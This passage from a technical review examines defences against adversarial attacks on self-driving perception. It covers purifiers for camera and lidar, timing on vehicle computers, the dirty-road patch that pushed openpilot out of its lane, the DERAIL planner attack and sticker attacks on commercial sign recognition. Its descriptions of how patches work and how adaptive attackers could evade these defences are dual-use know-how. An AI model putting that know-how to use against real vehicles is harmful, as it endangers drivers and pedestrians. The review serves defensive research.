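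Even this best result is far from ordinary driving. If a stickered sign stays in view for four seconds, a car would have to pass one about every 32 seconds to reach 13%. ADAV would still be worth using if missing every object in view is much worse than the errors ADAV introduces on clean frames.

The gate worked well only on large patches. It flagged 95% of attacked frames when the patch was more than 0.8 times its original size, and 52% when it was smaller. Mu considers this acceptable because small patches are weaker attacks. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that the gate also flagged about 19% of clean frames.

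The timings suggest a much lower false-alarm rate. On clean video, ADAV took only 2 ms longer per frame than the detector alone. If a flagged frame takes at least 34 ms longer, as the attacked videos suggest, ADAV flagged at most about 6% of clean frames. Both figures could be right if most false alarms occurred in the attacked videos, for example because a badly repaired frame had become the reference. Mu doesn't report where they occurred.

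### Where ADAV could fail

Mu added the test patches in software, moved them along random paths and varied their size between 0.2 and 2 times the original. Each patch appeared suddenly, at least one second into the video, when the queue already held clean outputs. A sticker on a real sign comes into view at a distance and grows slowly. At 15 m/s, one that is 60 m away looks only about 14% larger half a second later, so D might never rise sharply.

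If the gate misses a patch, ADAV stores the attacked output as a clean one. Half a second later, it compares the next attacked frame with this output, finds little difference and accepts that frame too. A patch that is in view when the system starts would corrupt the queue in the same way. Mu suggests cleaning the first half second with another method, such as local gradient smoothing.

ADAV could mistake a new object for a patch. When a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car, the detector's output changes in one small region, which is also how ADAV recognises a patch. If the change were large enough to trigger the gate, ADAV could mask the pedestrian, and the repaired output without the pedestrian would become the next reference. The small loss in average clean mAP doesn't rule this out, because newly visible pedestrians are a tiny share of the objects in the videos, so a test would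 have to count them separately.

ADAV probably wouldn't help with the stickered stop sign. Changing one label from "Stop" to "Speed Limit 45" affects only a few of the 25,200 candidate boxes, so D would hardly change. The same applies to a patch that hides a single pedestrian.

Mu didn't test an adaptive attacker, who could exploit these weaknesses. Such an attacker could design a patch that keeps D below the threshold, or spread the patch's influence so that no square has an unusually high suspicion score. *Jujutsu* (2021), an earlier defence that also locates patches with saliency maps, notes that attackers can manipulate such maps, though the attacks it cites changed the whole image rather than one region.

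ADAV runs in real time only on clean video, though its title describes it as real-time. The BDD100K cameras record a frame every 33 ms, and ADAV took 50 ms per frame on attacked video, so it would have to skip about one frame in three during an attack. The times for the other methods depend heavily on implementation. Local gradient smoothing added 13 ms per frame in Mu's test but took 832 ms per image in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark. JPEG compression added 109 ms on the T4, while Chen and colleagues' filters took about 20 ms.

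## Measurements on vehicle-class computers, for cameras and lidar

Most of the correction times so far were measured on data-centre GPUs. For example, Mu ran ADAV on a T4, and Nguyen and colleagues timed NADD on an H100. Cars carry smaller processors, so researchers often test on Nvidia's Jetson boards, which range from the small Orin Nano to the larger AGX Orin. Some production cars use the related Orin-X chip, and Thor is Orin's successor.

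### Why data-centre timings don't carry over

An H100 can draw 700 W and move more than 3,000 GB a second between its memory and its processing cores. An AGX Orin draws at most about 60 W and moves about 200 GB a second, and an Orin Nano moves roughly a third as much data as the AGX Orin. Memory speed matters because a network has to fetch its weights and intermediate results from memory, and a diffusion purifier repeats this at every step. In a car, the purifier would also share the processor with detection, tracking and planning.

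*Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) gives times for the same purifiers on both kinds of processor. Its main example is VisionGuard, a diffusion purifier intended for drones. VisionGuard removes the noise in as few as 30 large steps, and a distilled version uses a smaller network trained to imitate the original. The Jetson Xavier NX in the table is older than the Orin series. CelebA-HQ contains face photographs, which are much larger than CIFAR-10 images.

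| Purifier | CIFAR-10, Xavier NX | CIFAR-10, A100 | Ratio | CelebA-HQ, Xavier NX | CelebA-HQ, A100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion | 4.70 s | 1.26 s | 3.7 | 214 s | 11.3 s | 19 |
| VisionGuard | 0.216 s | 0.053 s | 4.1 | 7.57 s | 0.341 s | 22 |
| Distilled VisionGuard | 0.137 s | 0.032 s | 4.3 | 3.15 s | 0.196 s | 16 |

The ratios differ because a CIFAR-10 image, at 32 by 32 pixels, is too small to use an A100's full capacity. VisionGuard needs about 40 times as much computation for a face photograph as for a CIFAR-10 image, which took 35 times as long on the Jetson but only 6.4 times as long on the A100. So no fixed factor converts A100 times to Jetson times, and tests on tiny images understate how much slower the Jetson is. If NADD slowed down as much as these purifiers did on the face photographs, its 1.08 s on an H100 would become 17 to 24 s on a Xavier NX.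 An Orin or Thor would be faster, but probably not by enough for driving.

All three purifiers lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 93.8% without a defence to 87.2% with ordinary diffusion, 89.8% with VisionGuard and 80.6% with the distilled version. Compared with ordinary diffusion, only the distilled version traded clean accuracy for speed on these images. Under PGD, accuracy rose from zero to 82.4% with VisionGuard and 63.6% with the distilled version. The break-even share of attacked images is therefore about 5% for VisionGuard and 17% for the distilled version. On aerial photographs, VisionGuard reduced clean accuracy from 87.1% to 70.9%.

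The robust scores are probably too high. On CIFAR-10, VisionGuard's accuracy was 68.5% under FGSM, lower than under PGD, which should be the stronger attack because it repeats the same kind of step. This suggests that the attacks did not account for the purifier. On the face photographs, VisionGuard kept 78.4% accuracy under an attack with BPDA and EOT, which Pikoulis and colleagues attribute to gradient masking. However, Athalye and colleagues broke several defences that relied on masked gradients. VisionGuard adds no fresh noise during its steps, so an attacker could calculate the true gradient instead of approximating it.

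### What a usable timing has to state

A reported timing should include the exact processor, the image resolution and the batch size. "Jetson Orin" can refer to boards with very different speeds. Batch size matters because batching raises throughput, but a camera delivers one frame at a time.

Software and numerical precision can change running time several-fold. *Normalise or condition?* (2026) timed small audio networks for drones on a Jetson Orin NX. With a standard GPU runtime, the networks took 3.4 to 6.7 ms, longer than on the board's CPU. With Nvidia's TensorRT and 16-bit numbers, they took 1.2 to 1.5 ms, and 8-bit numbers gave no further speedup. The standard runtime spent most of its time starting many small calculations on the GPU, an overhead that depends little on the number of parameters.

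Timings should also be reported with a list of what they exclude. *TuringPAI* (2026) describes a driving model from the carmaker XPeng that takes 257 ms on one Orin-X, using mixed 32-bit and 8-bit numbers. This figure covers the image and language networks on the GPU. It excludes preprocessing, data transfers, work on a separate accelerator and the part of the model that produces the driving action, so the full delay is longer.

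*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a good timing procedure, but its measurements come from a desktop RTX 4090D and don't show how long a detector would take in a car. It processes one scan at a time and makes 100 warm-up runs before timing 500. It waits for the GPU to finish each timed run, because otherwise the clock can stop while the GPU is still working. It reports the mean and the 95th percentile, though one scan in 20 may take longer than the 95th percentile. On the desktop GPU, one lidar detector took 38 to 48 ms on clean scans.

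Researchers also need to time the correction alongside the rest of the driving software, preferably in heavy traffic.

### How LightPure repairs an image in one pass

*LightPure* describes a purifier built for small vehicle and robot computers. DiffPure removes noise in many small steps, whereas LightPure uses a GAN's generator to remove it in one. A generator trained on nearly clean images tends to copy its input, including any attack. To prevent this, the training adds noise to each clean image x₀ twice:

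x₁ = √(1 − β₁) · x₀ + √β₁ · ε₁

x₂ = √(1 − β₂) · x₁ + √β₂ · ε₂

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are random noise, β₁ is 0.0167 and β₂ is 0.0331. The generator G takes x₂ and a random code z and estimates the clean image as x₀′ = G(x₂, z). Training then adds noise to this estimate to create x₁′, which should resemble x₁.

A second network, the discriminator D, sees x₂ together with either x₁ or x₁′ and estimates the probability that the image is the real x₁. The two networks have opposing losses:

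loss of D = −log D(x₁, x₂) − log(1 − D(x₁′, x₂))

loss of G = −log D(x₁′, x₂) + λ · (1 − SSIM(x₁, x₁′))

The discriminator's loss falls as it gets better at telling the two images apart. The first part of the generator's loss falls when the discriminator classifies x₁′ as the real image. The second part, weighted by λ = 3, uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. This part encourages the generator to preserve the features the classifier needs.

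In use, the camera image takes the place of x₁, because an attacked image resembles a slightly noisy one. The software adds noise once, runs the generator once and passes the result to the classifier. When training used only one noising step, robustness dropped by more than 50% because the generator learned to reproduce its input. This drop was especially associated with the SSIM loss.

LightPure adds a little over half as much noise as DiffPure does on CIFAR-10, if both scale pixel values the same way. The stickers on the stop sign would therefore remain at least as visible as they do in DiffPure. LightPure's generator has 45.6 million parameters, compared with 35.7 million in the DiffPure network tested alongside it, but LightPure is faster because it runs its network only once.

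### LightPure on the Jetson Orin Nano

The main tests used 32-by-32-pixel images from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. *LightPure* also compares the method with moving target defence, in which several classifiers vote on the label. The times below include classification.

| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without a defence | 94.4% | 97.3% |
| Reported loss with LightPure | about 4% | "<.01%" |
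| Time with LightPure | 110 ms | 90 ms |
| Time with moving target defence | 230 ms | 120 ms |

The paper elsewhere gives LightPure's latency as 200 ms and doesn't explain the difference. It also describes LightPure as about ten times as fast as DiffPure, although the DiffPure versions in this comparison used only 10 to 30 steps, while DiffPure's original CIFAR-10 setting corresponds to 100.

The reported loss on traffic signs is also unclear. The test set has 5,000 images, so a loss below 0.01% would mean no additional images were mislabeled. But LightPure's reported clean accuracy is around 96%, about one percentage point below the undefended classifier's. The 0.01 was probably meant as a fraction, which would make the loss up to 1 percentage point. If the gain under attack were 80 points, the break-even share would be about 1.2% with a loss of 1 point and about 0.01% with a loss of 0.01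 points.

LightPure's robust accuracy averaged more than 80% under what the paper calls a grey-box attack, a term it defines in two ways. In one definition, the attacker is oblivious, knowing the classifier but nothing about the purifier. In the other, the attacker knows the design of both and prepares the attack on a substitute classifier. The second attacker is much more capable, so the score is hard to interpret.

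The white-box test was sounder. The attack calculated full gradients through the purifier and classifier, using EOT to average 20 of them at each step. It therefore avoided the adjoint method that Lee and Kim criticised. The results appear only in a bar chart without numerical labels. According to the text, LightPure kept notable robustness on the traffic signs, but CIFAR-10 was much harder to defend. The paper describes white-box attacks as less realistic because they require physical access to the device, but an attacker could get that access by buying the same model of car.

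Combining LightPure with adversarial training slightly improved grey-box robustness but slightly lowered clean accuracy. Lee and Kim instead found that purification made a hardened network less robust, but they used an attack that accounted for the purifier.

The times are averages over 1,000 images processed one at a time. They exclude sensor and actuator delays, and the paper reports no tail latency or tests alongside other driving software. The purifier's 174 MB of memory corresponds to 32 bits per parameter, so switching to 16-bit numbers might make it faster.

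LightPure could suit a system that finds a traffic sign and then classifies a small crop of it. The 90 ms would be a small part of the 1.5 seconds available in the stop sign example, and even 200 ms would fit. But the system has to find the sign first, and the experiments didn't include stickers. Each new dataset also requires training a new generator and searching for suitable noise levels.

Whole frames would take much longer to process. An image of 256 by 256 pixels has 64 times as many pixels as the test images. If LightPure's time grew by the same factor as VisionGuard's did on the Xavier NX, it would take about 3 s per image of that size. A full-HD frame has about 32 times as many pixels as a 256 by 256 image.

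### Removing false points from a lidar scan

Lidar corrections can work on individual points. Random sampling discards a random share of them, which disrupts attacks that depend on exact positions. But it doesn't distinguish false points from real ones. If it discards half, about 30 points remain from an attack with 60 false points, while only about six remain from a pedestrian 40 m away who reflects about a dozen.

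Statistical outlier removal looks for isolated points. For each point i, it calculates the average distance dᵢ to the k nearest neighbours and removes the point if

dᵢ > μ + α · σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances over the whole scan, and developers choose α. A compact cluster of false points survives because each point has close neighbours. Real points lie farther apart as distance increases, so the filter may remove distant objects instead. Neither method can restore the points of an obstacle that a laser attack has hidden.

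Learned methods try to rebuild the missing shape. *PCLD* (2024) lists DUP-Net, IF-Defense and PointDP as earlier methods that purify the points before they reach the network. PCLD uses diffusion to clean the network's internal features, layer by layer. Its tests used classifiers, which give one label to a whole point cloud, so they don't show how well it would work for finding objects in a road scene.

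Another approach converts the scan into a range image. A point at (x, y, z) lies at distance r = √(x² + y² + z²) from the sensor. Its horizontal angle, atan2(y, x), determines the pixel's column; its vertical angle, arcsin(z/r), determines the row; and the pixel stores r. A 64-channel lidar can thus produce a regular grid of 64 by 1,024 pixels, to which image methods apply.

LiDAR-SPD (Cai and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of projection with a diffusion model to protect 3D object detectors. In *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* (2025), Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues argue that such diffusion models are too demanding for vehicle computers, but they don't give the models' running times.

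### DU-AP and its five layers

Gkillas and colleagues built a smaller purifier, called DU-AP (Deep Unrolled Adversarial Purification), to protect segmentation networks. These networks assign every point to a class such as road, car or person. DU-AP looks for a repaired range image Y that stays close to the attacked one, Y′, and also looks like an ordinary scan:

minimise ½‖Y′ − Y‖² + λ·R(Y) + μ·‖D·Y‖² over Y

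The term R is learned from data, D calculates differences between horizontal neighbours, and λ and μ weight the two terms. The last term favours smooth surfaces. But the edge of a pedestrian against a distant wall is a real jump in range, so too much smoothing would create points floating between the pedestrian and the wall.

To solve the problem, DU-AP introduces an auxiliary image B and alternates between two steps:

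Y ← Y − η · [ (Y − Y′) + b·(Y − B) + μ·DᵀD·Y ]

B ← G(Y)

The first step smooths Y while keeping it close to the input and to B. (The published equation reverses the sign of the B term, probably by mistake.) In the second step, a small convolutional network, G, removes what remains of the attack. An ordinary solver would repeat these steps until the image stopped changing. DU-AP instead uses a technique called deep unrolling, which runs them exactly five times and treats each repetition as one layer of a network whose weights are learned from examples.

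### DU-AP's results

The attack used PGD to change each value in the range image by up to ε. On SemanticPOSS, a set of campus scans, this was nearly twice as harmful as attacking the original 3D points, because converting those points into an image rounds away some of the changes. However, setting individual pixels in the range image requires access to the data between the lidar and the network. The paper gives no unit for ε. If the unit is metres, ε = 6 would allow very large and obvious changes.

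The scores are intersection over union (IoU), averaged over the classes. For each class, IoU is the number of points both predicted and labelled as that class, divided by the number predicted or labelled as it. ATOP is a GAN-based purifier. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Scans | Attacked | Adversarial retraining | ATOP | DU-AP | Unattacked | Loss recovered by DU-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
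| SemanticKITTI (city streets), ε = 6 | 0.469 | 0.557 | 0.574 | 0.593 | 0.647 | 70% |
| SemanticPOSS (campus), ε = 6 | 0.365 | 0.431 | 0.445 | 0.460 | 0.527 | 59% |
| Demo vehicle, ε = 2 | 0.361 | 0.384 | 0.412 | 0.437 | 1 by definition | 12% |

DU-AP had the best average score in every test. On SemanticPOSS, it recovered 57 to 59% of the lost IoU at the three attack strengths, although the figure in the paper's text is more than 60% throughout. Despite its high average, DU-AP was weak on cars. At ε = 6, the attack lowered their IoU from 0.787 to 0.417, and DU-AP raised it to 0.547, compared with 0.671 for retraining. DU-AP did better with people, raising their IoU from 0.671 to 0.743, close to the 0.765 before the attack.

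Gkillas and colleagues collected scans on a 20-minute urban route, using the demo vehicle with a Jetson Orin and a 16-channel lidar. They had no correct labels for these scans, so they used the network's predictions on the clean scans as the reference. An unattacked scan therefore scores 1 automatically, and the rise from 0.361 to 0.437 closes only about an eighth of the gap to 1. Because the score measures agreement with those predictions, if the network mistook a pedestrian for a pole in the clean scan, repeating that mistake after purification would count as correct.

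DU-AP has 0.05 million parameters, compared with 5 million for ATOP and 4 million for the segmentation network. Gkillas and colleagues argue from these counts that DU-AP can run in real time, but they report no running time in milliseconds. A convolution applies the same weights at every pixel, so a network with few parameters can still need a lot of computation. At 64 by 1,024 pixels, DU-AP would need roughly 3 to 16 billion multiplications, depending on whether its five layers share weights. ResNet-50 needs about 4 billion for a standard photograph. An Orin could probably run DU-AP within the 100 ms between scans of a typical lidar, but this would need to be confirmed by measurement.

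The paper also reports no score for clean scans after DU-AP, so the loss L is unknown. On SemanticKITTI, the gain at ε = 6 was 0.124. If L were only 0.005, DU-AP would improve the overall score only when more than about 4% of scans were under attack. Nor does the paper test an attack designed to survive DU-AP. DU-AP's layers have ordinary gradients, so an adaptive attacker could run PGD through the purifier and the segmentation network together, as Athalye and Carlini did with HGD.

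Pikoulis and colleagues describe a camera purifier with a similar design, confusingly named LightPure. It replaces the horizontal smoothing with a wavelet filter, which separates coarse shapes from fine detail and weakens the detail. On driving images from BDD100K, it runs at 17 frames a second, or about 59 ms per frame if it handles one at a time. It is far faster than the diffusion purifiers in the comparison, but Pikoulis and colleagues don't name the processor in the text. At 17 frames a second, it would have to skip almost half the frames from a camera recording 30 a second.

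### Little room on current vehicle computers

Several driving models from 2026 already use much or all of the time available on the vehicle's processor. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) reports a method that cut the average delay of two models on a vehicle-mounted AGX Orin, one from 1,710 to 870 ms and the other from 5,105 to 3,733 ms. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 26 m in 870 ms, and any correction step would add to that delay.

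XPeng's platform has two Orin-X chips, and the 257 ms for its model was measured on only one of them. If the other chip had spare capacity, it could run the correction without slowing the driving model's calculations, but the driving model would still have to wait for the corrected image.

Faster hardware and software will help, though the gains vary between processors. *FlashDrive* (2026) applied the same optimisations to a driving model on five GPUs. These made the model 4 times as fast on a Jetson Thor, 4.7 times as fast on a workstation GPU, where it reached 151 ms, and 6 times as fast on an RTX 4090. LightPure's tenfold speed advantage over DiffPure on the Orin Nano may also differ on a Thor.

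Diffusion purifiers are much further from real-time use with object detectors that process whole images. *ODPure* (2026) defends detectors against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. It takes about 15 s per image on a desktop RTX 3090, almost all of it in the diffusion steps. The paper proposes it for offline checks and cloud-assisted verification, and suggests distillation as a way to run it on board. Even a hundredfold speedup would leave it at about 150 ms per image on that desktop GPU.

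## Closed-loop simulation and tests on real vehicles

A correction's score on recorded frames does not reliably predict how well a car will drive with it. Chen and colleagues ran openpilot's network on recordings, and DU-AP's demo vehicle only collected scans, so neither test used corrected inputs to steer a car. In a closed-loop test, the system's output moves the car, and the car's new position determines the next image.

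### From one wrong frame to a lane departure

Openpilot's lane centring shows that scoring a correction frame by frame can make it look worse or better than it is on the road. The software processes 20 camera frames a second and may turn the steering by at most 0.25° every 10 ms. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dirty Road Can Attack* that even an extreme error in one frame can therefore turn the steering by only 1.25° before the next frame arrives. At 72 km/h, this moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm, so a correction that fails on an isolated frame has almost no effect on the car's position.

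Each additional wrong frame adds to the steering angle already reached. If the steering keeps turning as fast as its limit allows, the sideways movement grows roughly with the cube of the number of frames. At the same speed, 18 wrong frames in a row (0.9 seconds) would move an ordinary-sized car about half a metre sideways. In a lane 2.7 m wide, a typical car crosses the line after moving 0.285 m.

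The average error per frame doesn't show whether the car will drift. Errors that remain after correction largely cancel out in the steering if they point left and right at random, but even a smaller error makes the car drift if it always points left. At 20 m/s, a heading error of half a degree moves the car 17 cm sideways every second. If the lane detector then works properly again, its output will show the drift and the controller will steer back. Ordinary recorded video doesn't show the drift or the recovery.

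### The dirty road patch

Sato and colleagues attacked the 2020 version of openpilot with a patch like those road crews stick over cracks. Its grey pattern looks like dirt to a driver and is darker than the lane lines, which stay visible in their true positions. The patch makes the network output lane lines that bend to one side.

Designing such a patch requires a model of the car's movement, because once the attack starts to work, the camera views the patch from positions that aren't in the original recording. Sato and colleagues calculated the car's path from its steering commands and warped the recorded frames to match. When they tried EOT, which doesn't model the car's response, the success rate was lower by more than 50%.

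In 80 scenarios from real drives, the attack pushed the car out of its lane at least 97.5% of the time, on average within 0.903 seconds, which is less than the 2.5 seconds Sato and colleagues assume an attentive driver takes to react to a hazard. They then connected openpilot to the LGSVL driving simulator, where the attacked car hit a barrier in all 100 highway runs and a truck in all 100 runs on a local road.

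For a test on a real vehicle, the researchers installed openpilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry and placed cardboard boxes beside its lane. The car hit the boxes in all ten attacked runs and in none of the ten runs without the attack. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the attacked runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and the automatic emergency braking never triggered.

In this test, Sato and colleagues replaced the lane detector's output with attacked lane positions saved from the simulator, rather than putting a patch on the road. The result shows how false lane positions affect a real car with its other safety features switched on. It can't show whether a correction would have helped, because the attack entered the software after the stage where a correction would act.

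### Five corrections in front of the lane detector

Sato and colleagues did test corrections in the 80 recorded scenarios:

| Correction | Strengths tested |
|---|---|
| JPEG compression | quality 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 and 1 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 7 bits per colour down to 2 |
| Added Gaussian noise | standard deviation from 0.001 to 0.1, with pixel values from −1 to 1 |
| Median filter | squares 5, 10, 15 and 20 pixels wide |
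| Autoencoder, as in MagNet | four designs, trained on driving images |

For each strength, they counted how often the attack still succeeded and how often the car stayed in its lane without a patch. Each correction reduced the attack's success at some strength, but the car then also left its lane in some scenarios without a patch. At strengths where the car stayed in its lane in every scenario without a patch, the attack still succeeded in 99 to 100% of the 80 scenarios, so at most one attack failed. In terms of the break-even rule, these strengths caused no loss on clean driving but brought almost no gain.

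The stronger settings probably damaged the lane lines. The network takes images of 512 by 256 pixels, in which a distant lane line is very thin. A median filter 20 pixels wide would erase it.

On still images, such filters often did well until attackers optimised against them. Here they failed even though the paper describes no attempt to optimise the patches in this way. Sato and colleagues suggest that they failed because they were designed for faint digital perturbations, whereas the patch has a visible pattern that must still work after being printed and photographed.

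Staying in the lane is a more relevant measure than clean accuracy, but it is coarse, because a car that weaves within its lane still passes. Also, 80 successes out of 80 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%, which would be intolerable on the road.

### Planning with uncertain lane lines

If the software can't repair the image, it can still account for how unreliable the result is. Jiao, Liang and colleagues built a system that does this for openpilot (*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, 2021). Their team included several of the patch attack's inventors.

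Openpilot's planner averages the left lane line, the right lane line and a path that the network predicts directly, weighting each by the network's confidence in it. As the car approaches the patch, confidence in the lane lines drops sharply, and the average shifts towards the predicted path. That path bends too, so the weighting doesn't protect the car.

Jiao and colleagues use the drop in confidence as a gate. Below a threshold, the system relies on an estimate of how uncertain each point on the lane lines is:

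σ² = σ²_data + σ²_model

The first term is a variance that the network learns to output along with each point, and it covers noise in the image. The second covers gaps in the network's training. To estimate it, the system runs the network T = 20 times, randomly switching off a fifth of the units in some layers each time, and measures how much the results μₜ differ from their mean μ̄:

σ²_model = (1/T) · Σ (μₜ − μ̄)²

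The planner then moves each lane line inwards by σ. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the two lines usually meet somewhere ahead and enclose a roughly triangular area that is probably safe. A path through this area gives more weight to the less uncertain line. The planner blends it with openpilot's original path according to the confidence c:

path = (1 − c) · bounded path + c · original path

At a confidence of 0.3, for example, the bounded path supplies 70% of the result. The system also keeps the lane positions from the last seven frames (0.35 seconds) and uses whichever has the highest confidence. It brakes hard if the car is going too fast given how uncertain the view ahead is.

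Closed-loop tests in LGSVL varied the patch's position and the share of its pixels that were altered. The original openpilot deviated by 0.8 to 1.2 m, while the new system deviated by 0.1 to 0.4 m, a reduction of 55 to 91%, and stayed in its lane. In a separate test on highway recordings, with the speed fixed at 20 m/s, the deviation still fell by about 67%, so the new planning helped even when the car couldn't slow down.

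The stored frames probably help mainly at the start. One patch in the team's earlier work was 96 m long, and a car travelling at 20 m/s would take almost five seconds to cross it, but all seven stored frames could show the patch after only 0.35 seconds.

The system processed about 20 frames a second, just enough to keep up with openpilot's camera, but the paper doesn't name the processor. It also doesn't report how often confidence falls below the threshold in ordinary driving, for example on roads with worn markings. Each such false alarm could make the car brake hard. Any pattern that lowers confidence could do the same, and an adaptive attacker could instead look for a patch that bends the detected lane lines while keeping confidence high, but Jiao and colleagues tested neither attack.

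The approach suits lane keeping because uncertainty about a position can be measured as a distance, and the planner can stay clear of the doubtful area. Uncertainty about whether a sign reads "Stop" or "Speed Limit 45" does not correspond to a distance. The planner could slow down when a sign's label is doubtful, but it would still need the map or a corrected image to determine whether to stop.

### Filters in front of end-to-end planners

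Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, tested filters on planners that turn camera images directly into a path. Their attack, DERAIL, exploits how these planners choose from a fixed set of candidate paths, which ranges from 20 in DiffusionDrive to 16,384 in GTRS-Dense. A network scores the candidates, and the planner returns the highest-scoring one without separately checking whether it leads into another car. A small change to the image can therefore replace a safe path with a completely different one.

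The attack used 20 steps of PGD with full knowledge of the planner and changed pixel values in the front camera image by up to 8/255. It pushed the planner towards driving straight ahead too fast, leaving the road or braking suddenly. The filters were colour jitter (small changes in colour and brightness), spatial smoothing and Gaussian noise, applied to the images from all three cameras. The paper describes no attack that took the filters into account.

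The table shows the driving score, from 0 to 1, with the share of scenarios that ended in an at-fault collision in brackets.

| Planner | Clean, no filter | Attacked, no filter | Attacked, colour jitter | Attacked, smoothing | Attacked, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.93 (1%) | 0.39 (44%) | 0.50 (37%) | 0.62 (27%) | 0.55 (34%) |
| GTRS-DP | 0.76 (15%) | 0.20 (54%) | 0.22 (54%) | 0.21 (55%) | 0.26 (53%) |
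| GTRS-Aug | 0.80 (14%) | 0.28 (45%) | 0.32 (41%) | 0.30 (42%) | 0.31 (43%) |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.82 (11%) | 0.44 (37%) | 0.43 (38%) | 0.44 (39%) | 0.40 (41%) |

Smoothing recovered about 43% of the score that DiffusionDrive had lost, but the planner still caused a collision in more than a quarter of the scenarios. The filters barely helped the three GTRS planners, and noise made GTRS-Dense slightly worse.

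Bouzidi and colleagues did not score clean images with a filter applied, so the loss in clean score, L, is unknown. If smoothing lowered DiffusionDrive's clean score by 0.01, it would raise the average score only when more than about 4% of frames were attacked.

They also report that the attack success rate stayed at 100% with every filter. This figure adds little because any drop below the clean score, however small, counts as a success. A filter that slightly degraded driving by itself would therefore be recorded as a successful attack. In another of their tests, a patch with a random texture had a 100% success rate on GTRS-Aug, even though the planner scored 0.82 both with and without the patch.

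DERAIL also has a patch version, which Bouzidi and colleagues added digitally to vehicles a few metres ahead. The patch raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 1.3% to 13.6%. They didn't test the filters against it, although it is closer to what an attacker on the road could do. They suggest checking the chosen path with ordinary geometry before the car follows it as a better defence, but they didn't test that either.

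### Whether DERAIL's benchmark is closed-loop

Bouzidi and colleagues describe their scoring as closed-loop, but it uses the NAVSIM benchmark, which *NAVSIM* (2024) presents as a non-reactive simulation. The planner receives the sensor data for one moment and returns a path for the next four seconds. A simulated controller then drives along this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. *BLUE* (2026) notes that the benchmark doesn't query the planner again during those four seconds, so errors can't build up from one decision to the next. *S2Planner* (2026) cautions that the score doesn't measure long-term closed-loop behaviour.

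The test isn't closed-loop by this report's definition, because the corrected image never affects a later image. This could make a filter look worse than it would in a car, since a single failure determines four seconds of driving, whereas a real planner would replace the bad path as soon as a later frame came out right. It could also make a filter look better, since the benchmark misses any slow drift that takes longer than four seconds to become dangerous.

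The scores still carry some information about closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in the CARLA simulator. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. An older measure, the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove, did much worse. Across seven planners, its correlation with the closed-loop score was −0.36, which could easily be chance. (A perfect measure of error would score −1.)

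The two benchmarks differed most in how they ranked SafeDrive, a very cautious planner. It came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop, where driving too slowly lowers the score. A filter that made a planner hesitant could therefore look better on NAVSIM than it should. All eight planners drove without attacks or filters, so the correlation of 0.90 may not hold for DERAIL's results.

### Testing commercial sign recognition

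Wang and colleagues tested the complete sign recognition system in four recent car models from popular US brands, judging it by what it displayed to the driver. They printed stop signs and 25 mph signs with stickers meant to hide the signs. The stickers came from three published attacks, including the algorithm behind Eykholt and colleagues' stop sign, and each attack used two public models. Of the 30 combinations tested, 28 had no effect.

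Both successful combinations affected stop signs in the same car and worked in all three runs. That car read the attacked speed limit signs correctly. Overall, 6.67% of the combinations succeeded, compared with an average of 51.6% when the attacks' inventors transferred them between public models.

With only three runs per combination, a result of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 63%. The cars also drove at 5 mph for safety, so they took more than 20 seconds to cover the last 50 m, compared with just over three seconds at 15 m/s. The stickers therefore had to keep the sign hidden for much longer than on an ordinary road. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but this counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four.

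They suggest that the cars' memory of signs explains much of the low success rate. To test this memory, they displayed a sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds.

To estimate the effect on an attack, they divided the approach into m segments, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign. If fᵢ is the attack's success rate in segment i, the earlier calculation over ten frames generalises to

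hiding a sign = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − f_m)

Stickers made with Eykholt and colleagues' algorithm and full knowledge of the model hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average. Their estimated success rate over the car's whole approach to the sign was 6.6%. The stickers worked in every frame from 25 to 30 m away but in 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m, where the car would have detected and stored the sign.

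Memory can't explain all of the road results, though, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the attacks fooled had it. Differences between the commercial and public networks must also have affected the results.

### What sign memory requires of a correction

If an attack hides a sign, a correction doesn't have to succeed in every frame. Suppose the approach lasts four seconds and the car needs to see a sign for one second to store it. If a correction restores the sign in 30% of the one-second segments, and the segments are independent, the car would store the sign in 76% of approaches (1 − 0.7⁴). A slow correction that repairs only some frames could also be enough, depending on how many detections the car needs. The tests show only that one second of viewing was sufficient.

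A false sign is harder to handle, because a correction that removes it in 90% of the segments would still let it into memory in 34% of approaches (1 − 0.9⁴). For the stickered stop sign, the correction has to get "Stop" into memory and keep "Speed Limit 45" out. The tests don't show whether a later correct reading would replace a wrong one.

Memory also makes some of a filter's errors on clean frames more harmful than others, although clean accuracy weights them equally. If the filter occasionally blurs away a real sign, the car can rely on another frame, but if it occasionally makes an advertisement look like a speed limit sign, the car may store the mistake until it has passed the advertisement.

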